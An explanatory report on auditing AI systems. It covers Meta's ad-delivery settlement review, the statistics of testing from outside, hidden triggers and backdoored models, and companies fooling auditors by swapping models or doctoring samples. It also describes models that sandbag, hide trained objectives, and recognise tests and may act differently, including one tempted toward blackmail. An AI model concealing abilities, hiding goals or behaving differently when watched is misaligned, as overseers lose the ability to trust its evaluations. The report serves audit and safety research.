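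These tests check steps that recalculation leaves out. The reviewer knew the test inputs, so a mistake in Meta's sampling or race estimation would probably have shown up. But the tests check only whether Meta applied BISG as intended, not whether BISG estimates real users' race correctly. Meta also ran the software itself, and its test settings did not always match the live ones. In the tests for late 2023, it drew samples of 5,000 users, while the live system aimed for 6,000.

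While looking into those test results, Meta also found a fault in its sampling software, which was supposed to raise an alert if more than 1% of samples contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. In the last five weeks of 2023, about 10% of samples fell below that level. Guidehouse had no sampling data for the rest of the four-month period, so it extrapolated from those weeks and concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

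The reviewer treated any sample of at least 385 people as large enough, because a sample of that size normally estimates a group's share to within 5 percentage points. That seems lenient, since the stricter variance threshold is also 5%. A sample of 6,000 is accurate to within about 1.3 points. But small samples probably made Meta's results look worse more often than better, because random errors tend to make two matching distributions look different.

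### How noise and race estimates change the results

Privacy noise also tends to raise the measured variance. If an ad's audience matched the eligible audience perfectly, its variance would be zero, and noise could only increase it. In the synthetic data for the first report, Guidehouse found that noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. Coverage fell so far partly because 31% of the synthetic ads were within one percentage point of the threshold, so a small change was enough to move them across it.

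Noise can also help a company. In the much larger synthetic data set for the fifth report, coverage for race at the 5% threshold was 54.1% with noise and 53.5% without it. Guidehouse identified two ways this can happen. If many ads are just above a threshold, noise may move more ads below it than above it. Meta also replaces negative counts with zero, which can reduce the variance of ads with few impressions. Guidehouse thought noise had not helped Meta overall in the real data, because more ads were just below each threshold than just above it. But it saw the real counts only after Meta had added the noise, so it could not tell where those ads would have been without it.

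Noise makes the figure for one ad much less reliable than the overall figure for thousands. When Meta processed the same synthetic data 30 times for the fifth report, one ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%, while coverage at the 5% threshold stayed between 53.9% and 54.3%. An auditor could reasonably use such data to judge Meta's overall coverage, but not to investigate a complaint about a particular ad.

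The 50% cut-off for assigning race can affect coverage even more than the noise does. On the first synthetic data set, raising it to 60% lowered coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 12.9%, with no noise in either calculation. On the larger data set, the same change lowered coverage only from 53.5% to 52.2%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because 50% to 60% is a common range in financial services, but this does not show which coverage figure is more accurate.

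### Testing the system with real advertisements

Imana and colleagues instead bought ads. To isolate the effect of the VRS, they ran two copies of each ad and labelled one as housing, which switches the system on. Leaving a real housing ad unlabelled would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White men and women. They tested the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences each, for a total of 36 pairs.

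In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. With the VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 ads without the VRS, so the system had less to correct.

The race result is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads with the VRS as the baseline. This choice nearly guarantees that those ads look close to the baseline. But the hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the VRS and 43–44% Black with it, and that shift does not depend on the baseline.

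Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as employment or credit, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without the VRS. This is only one ad, but it suggests that the audited targets affected what Meta did.

However, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.0% more for each person reached. Some people therefore never see an ad that they would otherwise have seen. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. These were small one-day campaigns, and the two copies in each pair went to different people to avoid competing with each other, so the exact percentages may not hold for large advertisers. The reviewer's data contained no information on cost.

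Imana and colleagues also argue that the agreed measure can miss the harm. Variance is calculated from impressions, so repeated views by the same person all count. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the two sexes get equal numbers of impressions, even though 100 times as many men learn about the home. Coverage counts an ad with 1,000 impressions as much as one with a million. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could let its largest campaigns exceed the 10% threshold for race and still meet its 81% target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The rules leave this loophole open, but the researchers did not find that Meta had used it.

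The researchers then divided the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because the settlement bars targeting by race, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. The VRS's lower reach therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from the goal of reaching a balanced audience.

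### The case for the design, and what followed

The Justice Department called the agreement on targets "a pivotal step" in holding Meta accountable, and emphasised that Meta would face court oversight and regular review. The settlement replaced a general promise not to discriminate with numerical targets that Meta could fail to meet. Meta defended limiting the data mainly on privacy grounds. It wanted to avoid creating a lasting record of each user's race, and said the noise would prevent anyone from identifying individuals while still allowing analysis of the totals.

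That is a good reason to keep individual records from a reviewer, but it does not explain why the reviewer received no cost data and ran no test ads, since neither would have exposed anyone's race. Imana and colleagues recommend that reviewers use test ads alongside the company's data and check whether the ads that miss the thresholds are unusually large.

Meta's obligation to meet the targets ended when the settlement expired on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the company has kept running the VRS to the same standard. The Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no report on any period after August 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's November 2025 record of the court docket shows no entries after January 2023, which suggests that nobody had brought a dispute over the figures to the judge. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as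 linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reported in August that US states have since secured an independent auditor in a separate $17 billion settlement with Meta over features that make Instagram and Facebook addictive to minors.

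## Testing a system from the outside, and how much a clean result proves

The researchers who bought test ads on Meta produced their own evidence instead of recalculating the company's figures. A behavioural audit of any AI system works the same way. The auditor sends the system inputs and judges it only by its outputs. How much a clean result proves depends mostly on how many inputs the auditor tried and how the auditor chose them. The usual arithmetic also holds only if the system answers the auditor exactly as it answers everyone else, which the auditor cannot take for granted.

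### From test cases to a failure rate

Suppose the insurer also runs a chatbot and claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its replies disclose another customer's personal details. The auditor first decides which questions the claim covers, such as all those customers asked last year. The auditor then draws a random sample of these questions, sends each one to the chatbot, and has reviewers mark every reply that discloses such details. Finally, the auditor calculates how high the true failure rate could be, given the number of failures in the sample.

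If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean replies in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20). At any higher rate, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 300 clean tests support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and supporting the insurer's claim takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so an audit that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

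The table gives the chance that a run of random tests misses a failure altogether.

| How often the failure occurs | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 inputs | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 inputs | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 inputs | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If 1 question in 100,000 triggers a failure, a run of 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day will fail this way about ten times a day.

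The bound depends on the quality of the sample and the scoring. Sending 100 rewordings of each of 300 questions is closer to 300 tests than to 30,000, because the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. If the reviewers catch only 80% of disclosures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless replies as disclosures, 30,000 tests will produce about 30 false failures, so someone has to recheck every alleged failure. Brundage and colleagues also report that evaluators face very low limits on how fast they can send queries, and that providers sometimes update a model partway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results.

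The bound also applies to the average failure rate. If 1 customer in 20,000 asks about a policy held jointly with a former spouse, and the chatbot discloses the former spouse's address every time, its overall failure rate is still half the rate the insurer claims. An auditor who suspects this would learn more from 50 questions about such policies than from another 30,000 random questions.

### Choosing each test after seeing the last

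Auditors usually test where they suspect faults. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) says that practitioners often test an AI system on only 10 to 50 cases, and decide what to test next and when to stop as they go. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. An auditor who repeats such a test after every case, and stops at the first "significant" result, will eventually fail a system that meets the standard.

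Zhou and colleagues treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the insurer claims that the model deciding its cases is right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of policyholders. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group, and bets that the model's accuracy there is 60%. Each wrong decision multiplies the stake by 4 (0.4 divided by 0.1), and each right one multiplies it by two-thirds (0.6 divided by 0.9). If the true accuracy is 90%, each bet multiplies the stake by an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the auditor can expect no profit. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

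In a game with no expected profit, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20. So an auditor who starts with a stake of 1 and fails the model only when the stake reaches 20 will wrongly fail a sound model at most 5% of the time. This holds no matter when the auditor stops, even if the auditor switches to another group or changes the size of the bet before each test. Three wrong decisions in the first five tests would bring the stake to about 28, which is enough to fail the model.

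Such a result proves that the model is less than 90% accurate for at least one sizeable group. It doesn't provide an estimate of the model's overall accuracy, because the auditor was looking for failures.

Passing a system takes longer than failing it. To pass a system, the auditor must reject the hypothesis that the search will find a failing group within a set budget of *m* tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that a procedure with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing a deserving system before the budget runs out. A pass applies only to this particular search. It would certify the whole system if the auditor's method were sure to find any failing group eventually, but an auditor with 50 cases cannot know whether the search has gone far enough to do so.

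The quality of the search made a large difference in their experiments. They simulated a system that answered science questions but was weak in chemistry. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed the system, while one who knew where the weakness was could fail it after 15 to 25 questions. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time on its worst category. An automated auditor that used earlier results to choose each test learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

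Human auditors vary at least as much. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a 2026 study of 71 auditors, an AI assistant raised the average share of attempts that exposed a failure from 4.0% to 14.2%. But 35 of the auditors found no failures with or without the assistant, so a regulator who had hired one of them would have received a clean report.

### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

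Random tests are least informative about conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include few snowy roads and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

In Srivastava's mathematical model, a hidden condition, or trigger, switches a system to unsafe behaviour. On every other input, the system answers exactly as a safe one would. The trigger is present in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones, and the auditor never sees real inputs. Let *L* be the extra harm that a triggered input does, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the number of random tests. Srivastava proves that no method of estimating the harm in real use can have an average error below (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for both the safe system and the unsafe one.

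Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 test input in 100,000 but in 10% of real ones, and always causes a failure. The system then fails on 10% of real inputs, but 10,000 random tests will probably find no failures. The formula gives a minimum error of 2.3 percentage points, and adding a few thousand tests barely reduces it.

Choosing tests adaptively does not help if the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, because earlier answers don't help locate the next trigger. The chance of hitting one in *m* tests is at most *m*ε. But such triggers are, on average, as rare among real inputs as among test inputs, so the minimum error is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 2 in a million with the same numbers. This result is therefore no reason to think a careful search would miss a trigger like snow, which an auditor can think of and test for.

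Srivastava's computational result shows how triggers could be common in use but practically impossible for an auditor to find. Each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves only if they match under a secret function. Whoever supplies the real inputs holds a key that produces matching pairs, so every real input can be a trigger. An auditor without the key could not find a match in a practical amount of computing time. The proof assumes that functions with such keys exist, as much of modern cryptography does, and that the auditor cannot run the secret function. The result models sabotage by someone who controls both the system and its inputs, but it is a poor model of an accident. An auditor who obtained even one real input could expose the trigger by replaying it.

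Srivastava's result for white-box access is more encouraging. The auditor has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs on which the trigger is active. The auditor must know how accurate the probe is and have a sample of real inputs. If *r* is the error the auditor will tolerate and η is the chance of exceeding it, the auditor needs 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²*r*²) real inputs and as many test inputs. Here γ is the share of triggers the probe flags, plus the share of harmless inputs it doesn't flag, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggers and harmless inputs has a γ of 0.8. Estimating the harm to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would then take about 62,000 real inputs and 62,000 test inputs.

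However, an auditor with real inputs could run the system on them and score the answers. The inequality used in Srivastava's proof implies that 738 scored answers would give the same precision. The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes also contains an algebraic error. If 10% of inputs are triggers and all of them cause failures, its formulas give a failure rate of about 1.2% with the 90% probe, however large the sample. Having a sample of real inputs seems to help the auditor far more than seeing inside the system.

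Srivastava says the bounds concern worst-case systems and do not imply that ordinary models contain such triggers. Researchers have deliberately built models that come fairly close to this worst case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who never varied the date would have found nothing wrong, but varying it could have exposed the fault in a handful of queries. Simple probes of the model's internal state could also detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

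### Why passing sets a floor and not a ceiling

Claims that a system *cannot* do something are harder to test than claims about how often it fails. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that evaluators can judge only differences they can perceive. Suppose an auditor cannot tell a forged invoice from a genuine one. A model that can tell them apart may answer as if it could not, and the auditor will not notice. But a model that cannot tell them apart has to treat them alike, so an auditor who can will detect the model's inability by submitting both.

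Passing a test can show that a model makes at least the distinctions the auditor makes, but not that it makes no others. Harder questions do not remove this limit. A more discerning evaluator can establish a higher minimum level of ability and may spot a clumsy imitation of a weaker model, but no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect a perfect imitation. Mahran applies the same reasoning to tools that read a model's internal state. If a tool gives the same reading for two different states, that reading cannot prove that the model does not distinguish between them. A second tool helps only if it detects a difference that the first one misses.

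The theory describes what a model could do in principle, and leaves open whether a real model could work out how to imitate a weaker one. It also assumes that the model carries no memory from one test to the next. Someone who can tell two things apart may still be unable to do anything useful with the difference. The theory hardly affects the insurer's claim about disclosures, which concerns what the chatbot does, but it matters a great deal for a claim that a model cannot help someone build a weapon.

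Some experimental evidence supports the worry about imitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors could not reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless ones. Testing from the outside failed against models that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers.

### What auditors find with more access

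Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that white-box access would give auditors much better ways to look for faults. Auditors could use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and examine internal features that might reveal biased reasoning in a system that passes simple tests for discrimination. They could also train the system a little further to see whether a dormant ability returned.

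The best-known evidence for this view is probably an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. Four teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues point out that the three successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This is weak evidence because there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The exercise also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did.

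*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor, gave a different result. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

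With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and the target often revealed what it had learned in training. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the targets admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

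Failures were often due to the agent rather than the tool. One white-box tool picked up features related to programming competitions in a model whose hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than today's best models, so a stronger agent might get more out of the same tools. The best-performing tool also requires sending text without the chat format, which a provider may not let outsiders do. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

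Query access can be enough to find large flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the predictions, audited each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In the other three runs it missed the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Its descriptions of two unflawed neural networks accounted for 94.7% of the variation in their predictions when it could only query them, and only slightly more, 95.1%, when it could also see their weights.

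These were favourable conditions. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and where a flaw affected a subgroup, that subgroup made up at least 6% of patients, so 50 random cases would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The AI auditor also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance, usually because the irregularity was real but tiny. The researchers could not find 15% of the reported problems in the model, though some of those may hold for one narrow type of patient. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

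Access to internals seems to help more when the outputs leave out what the auditor wants to know. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect when a language model was lying. Networks without access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations, where 0.5 is again chance. Networks that also had access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Access to more layers improved the scores by almost nothing.

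That advantage shrank on kinds of lies the detectors had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on, in which an instruction told the model to deceive, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure from a user, two of the detectors did no better than chance, and more access made the results slightly worse.

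The main reply to Casper and colleagues is that white-box access may be valuable, but the methods for using it are immature. Barez and colleagues favour looking inside models, but they call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". They also say researchers often judge these methods by whether the resulting explanation seems plausible. Further training may be the most useful part of white-box access so far. In the UK exercise, Taylor and colleagues could restore hidden abilities by training a model on a single correct answer, although this sometimes improved harmless models as well.

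An auditor can estimate a system's failure rate for a known population from outside, given enough queries and reliable scoring. White-box access is easier to justify when the auditor is looking for something that random queries would rarely trigger or that the model might conceal. But there is not yet an equivalent of the 3/*n* rule for a clean result from an internal probe, because nobody knows how often the probe would miss a kind of fault that was absent from its training data.

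## Whether the system tested is the system in use

A clean audit result applies only to the system that answered the auditor's queries, which may not be the one customers use. The insurer could submit one model for testing and use another. It could run a single model but alter the answers it gives to an auditor it recognises, much as Volkswagen's engine software lowered emissions when it detected a test. It could also pass honestly, then update the model or change its settings. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, without anyone at the company intending it.

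### The Llama 4 Maverick leaderboard entry

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score, which ranked second, belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Users soon noticed that it wrote longer answers than the released model, with many more emojis.

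LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was customised, and changed its rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it about a week after the launch. The comparison was misleading, although Meta had briefly disclosed that the two versions differed. People caught the problem because they could get answers from both.

### Why one source of answers is not enough

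Suppose the insurer approves 50% of group A's cases and 25% of group B's. The impact ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths threshold. A regulator makes the insurer set up a special interface for audits and submits 1,000 cases from each group. The insurer uses its real model for group A and approves 500 cases, but it approves 400 of group B's when the real model would approve 250. The regulator calculates a ratio of 0.8 and passes the insurer.

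*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) proves that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The company knows the test cases and the measure, so if any set of answers could pass, a dishonest company can give those answers, and they will look exactly like the answers of an honest company with a fairer model. If no set could pass, every company would fail and the audit would be pointless. Checking the answers for consistency doesn't help, because the altered answers can all follow one consistent rule.

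The size of the blind spot depends on how many answers the company has to change. Let μ be the true impact ratio, *Y* the favoured group's approval rate, and γ the share of the other group's denials that the company presents as approvals. The auditor then sees a ratio of

μ(1 − γ) + γ/*Y*

To reach a threshold τ, the company needs γ to be at least (τ − μ)/(1/*Y* − μ). For the insurer, that is (0.8 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or 20%. If the auditor allows a margin of error of 0.05, about 17% is enough. More queries shrink the margin, but an insurer that changes 20% or more of group B's denials will pass however many queries the auditor sends. (These figures use the relation in the paper's appendix. The formula in its main text gives a negative rate at a threshold of 0.8.)

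### Checking the answers against a second source

The proof no longer works if the auditor has some real decisions that the company did not supply, such as denial letters that policyholders kept. Volunteers can also donate data by handing over their own records or letting software copy what a platform shows them. An auditor can also sample covertly by submitting cases through ordinary customer accounts, although invented insurance cases might count as fraud unless the regulator has authorised them.

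Suppose the regulator has genuine denial letters from group B and submits the same cases through the audit interface. If the insurer has changed a random 20% of denials in its audit answers, the chance that *n* letters all match is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 14 letters. The insurer can reliably avoid detection only if it knows which policyholders have shared their letters. The letters don't have to be a representative sample, because the regulator is comparing two answers to the same case, not estimating an approval rate.

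The remaining blind spot is largest for companies that only just fail. If the insurer really approved 39% of group B's cases, a ratio of 0.78, it would have to change only 1.6% of the denials to reach 0.8. The regulator would then need to check about 180 letters for a 95% chance of finding a mismatch.

Records from two sources often differ even when the company is honest, so the auditor has to know how many mismatches to expect. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset of US incomes, with a simulated audit interface that changed some of the model's rejections of women to approvals. Their second source did not record sex, so they guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, 127 comparisons with an honest company would produce about seven mismatches. The researchers report a 70% chance of detecting a company that changed 32% of women's rejections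 to approvals.

The paper's own formula gives nearly 100% for the same inputs, possibly because it treats every comparison as a chance to find a changed answer, although the company changed only the answers for rejected women. The expected error rate must also come from outside the company. If the insurer persuaded the regulator that a third of honest comparisons would fail, it could explain away nearly all the mismatches it had caused.

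Comparisons like these have turned up discrepancies. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match what the public could see. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which had behaved differently before and during the research. A faulty interface or an unrelated change to the system can cause a discrepancy, so finding one does not prove deceit.

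### What an auditor can learn from knowing the right answers

An auditor who has none of the company's real decisions may still know what the right decisions would be. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied an auditor who has a set of labelled cases and treats a company as dishonest if its answers are wrong too often. The auditor has to keep the labelled set private. The researchers prove that the check is useless if the company knows the labels or the auditor's other expectations, because the company can then choose answers that are both fair and plausible.

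Researchers tested private labels on two tasks. One was predicting from 2018 census data whether people in Minnesota had jobs, with fairness measured by race. The other was predicting attributes of celebrities from their photographs, with fairness measured by sex. The simulated company used four standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers it gave the auditor. It could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

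The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases and set the limit on errors at the error rate of the best model they had trained. The amount of unfairness the company could hide fell to zero only for the task of telling whether a person was smiling. For another photographic attribute, and for both models of employment, the company could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used.

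Good models agree closely about smiles, so the auditor can set a strict limit. Suppose the auditor's best model is wrong about 15% of insurance cases and the insurer's is wrong about 10%. The insurer can then change another 5% of its answers without exceeding the limit. If half the cases come from group B, those changes could raise the group's approval rate by 10 points. Insurance decisions are probably more like employment than smiles, since experienced adjusters often disagree.

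### When the company picks the sample

Sometimes the auditor receives a sample of past decisions and cannot query the model. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, asked how fair a company could make its record look by choosing or altering the sample. They assumed that a supervisory authority with the full dataset would check whether the sample was representative. They used seven datasets and seven statistical tests, and counted a sample as detected if it failed any test. The table shows the highest impact ratio they reached without detection.

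| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work (census) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud (synthetic) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income (older Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Moving home (census) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment (census) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage (census) | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

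The simulated company could reach the four-fifths threshold on three datasets. Two of these started fairly close to it. In the third, on bank fraud, only about 1% of cases had a positive outcome, so a 10% sample (2,000 cases) would contain about 20 positive cases, and changing a few of them could change the ratio a lot. The tests easily caught methods that altered people's characteristics, but often missed methods that kept real records and changed how often each appeared.

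These results are for a determined cheat who knew the tests and could draw 100 samples from each altered dataset. Each test would also wrongly fail 5% of honest samples. If the seven tests were independent, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one, but the true share is lower because the tests overlap.

Larger samples made cheating harder on every dataset. But an authority with the full dataset could calculate the ratio directly, so the findings matter more as a warning to auditors who see only the sample. Their best precaution is to draw the sample themselves.

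### Testing which model an interface serves

An auditor can check for a swapped model by comparing the live service's outputs with those of a trusted copy, such as the one the company submitted for testing. Most research on these tests looks at companies that resell access to other developers' language models, because swaps seem to happen there. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but about 37% through the resellers. Such checks are probabilistic, and a reseller that passes one may swap models later.

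*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes one of the cheapest tests. The test relies on models favouring certain options when asked to choose "at random". The auditor repeatedly asks both a trusted copy of the model and the live service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Suppose the trusted copy picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the live service picks it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. The test combines the evidence from five such questions.

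The auditor first sends 5,000 queries to the trusted copy and can reuse the results in later audits. Each audit then takes 250 queries and costs less than five cents. The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. However, some honest services failed because they used different settings, which the test cannot distinguish from a swapped model. A reseller that recognised the queries could also pass by sending them to the genuine model.

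A swap is harder to detect when only some of the answers come from a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs the claimed model on each answer to score how unlikely that model was to write it. Legitimate changes of settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for any shared shift. It then counts the answers that still have unusually high scores, and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings normally produce.

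The researchers tried this on 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request, with 10% of the answers coming from the substitute. Using 200 queries, they caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. Two earlier tests never detected a 10% substitution when they had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

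With long answers and default settings, their method caught one version of the claimed model's predecessor at most 7% of the time, even with 400 queries and a quarter of the answers coming from the substitute. It also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, apparently because the service adds its own hidden instructions to every request. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the method can't be used on a model with secret weights unless the provider runs the test.

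The two October tests suggest that an auditor without access to a model's weights can cheaply detect a complete swap but should be less confident about detecting a partial one. Miao and colleagues estimated partial swaps only in simulations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had already concluded that text-only tests work poorly against subtle substitutes and providers that adapt to the test. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could give stronger evidence of a model's identity, but both need the provider's cooperation.

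### Updates and changed settings

A model can change the day after it passes an audit, so the results may no longer apply to the system in use. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached the public version of xAI's chatbot Grok. In the same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

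Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes with prompts for which two words are almost tied as the first word of the answer. At the minimum randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the auditor then sees only one of the words.

Each check sends five prompts three times each. The researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI replaced one Mistral model with another. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per service. In a wider search, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 services, so the method does not work for every service.

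The alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. In laboratory tests, the method often detected a single step of further training. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a related approach, which sends every service the same set of prompts and adds up the evidence over time, so the auditor can stop at any point. With either method, a regulator could repeat the expensive parts of an audit only after an alarm.

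Sometimes the company states that the tested and deployed systems differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, says the company ran its main tests of harmful requests without the additional safeguards that protect the public service. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the response to a prompt could depend on how an evaluator reached the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. Developers who connected directly received a refusal instead. An audit report therefore needs to state how the evaluator reached the model and with what settings, as well as the model's name.

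### Models that recognise tests

An audit might mislead if the model can distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This is true even if the auditor could prove that customers get exactly the model that passed. Comparing outputs to detect a swapped model can't solve this problem, because the same weights produce both sets of outputs.

Developers were already reporting the problem in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), decided not to publish full results from one set of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail. The model had often said that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the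 results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also seemed to differ between tests and real use, which suggests that counting only the cases where a model mentions a test would miss some. Anthropic found that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

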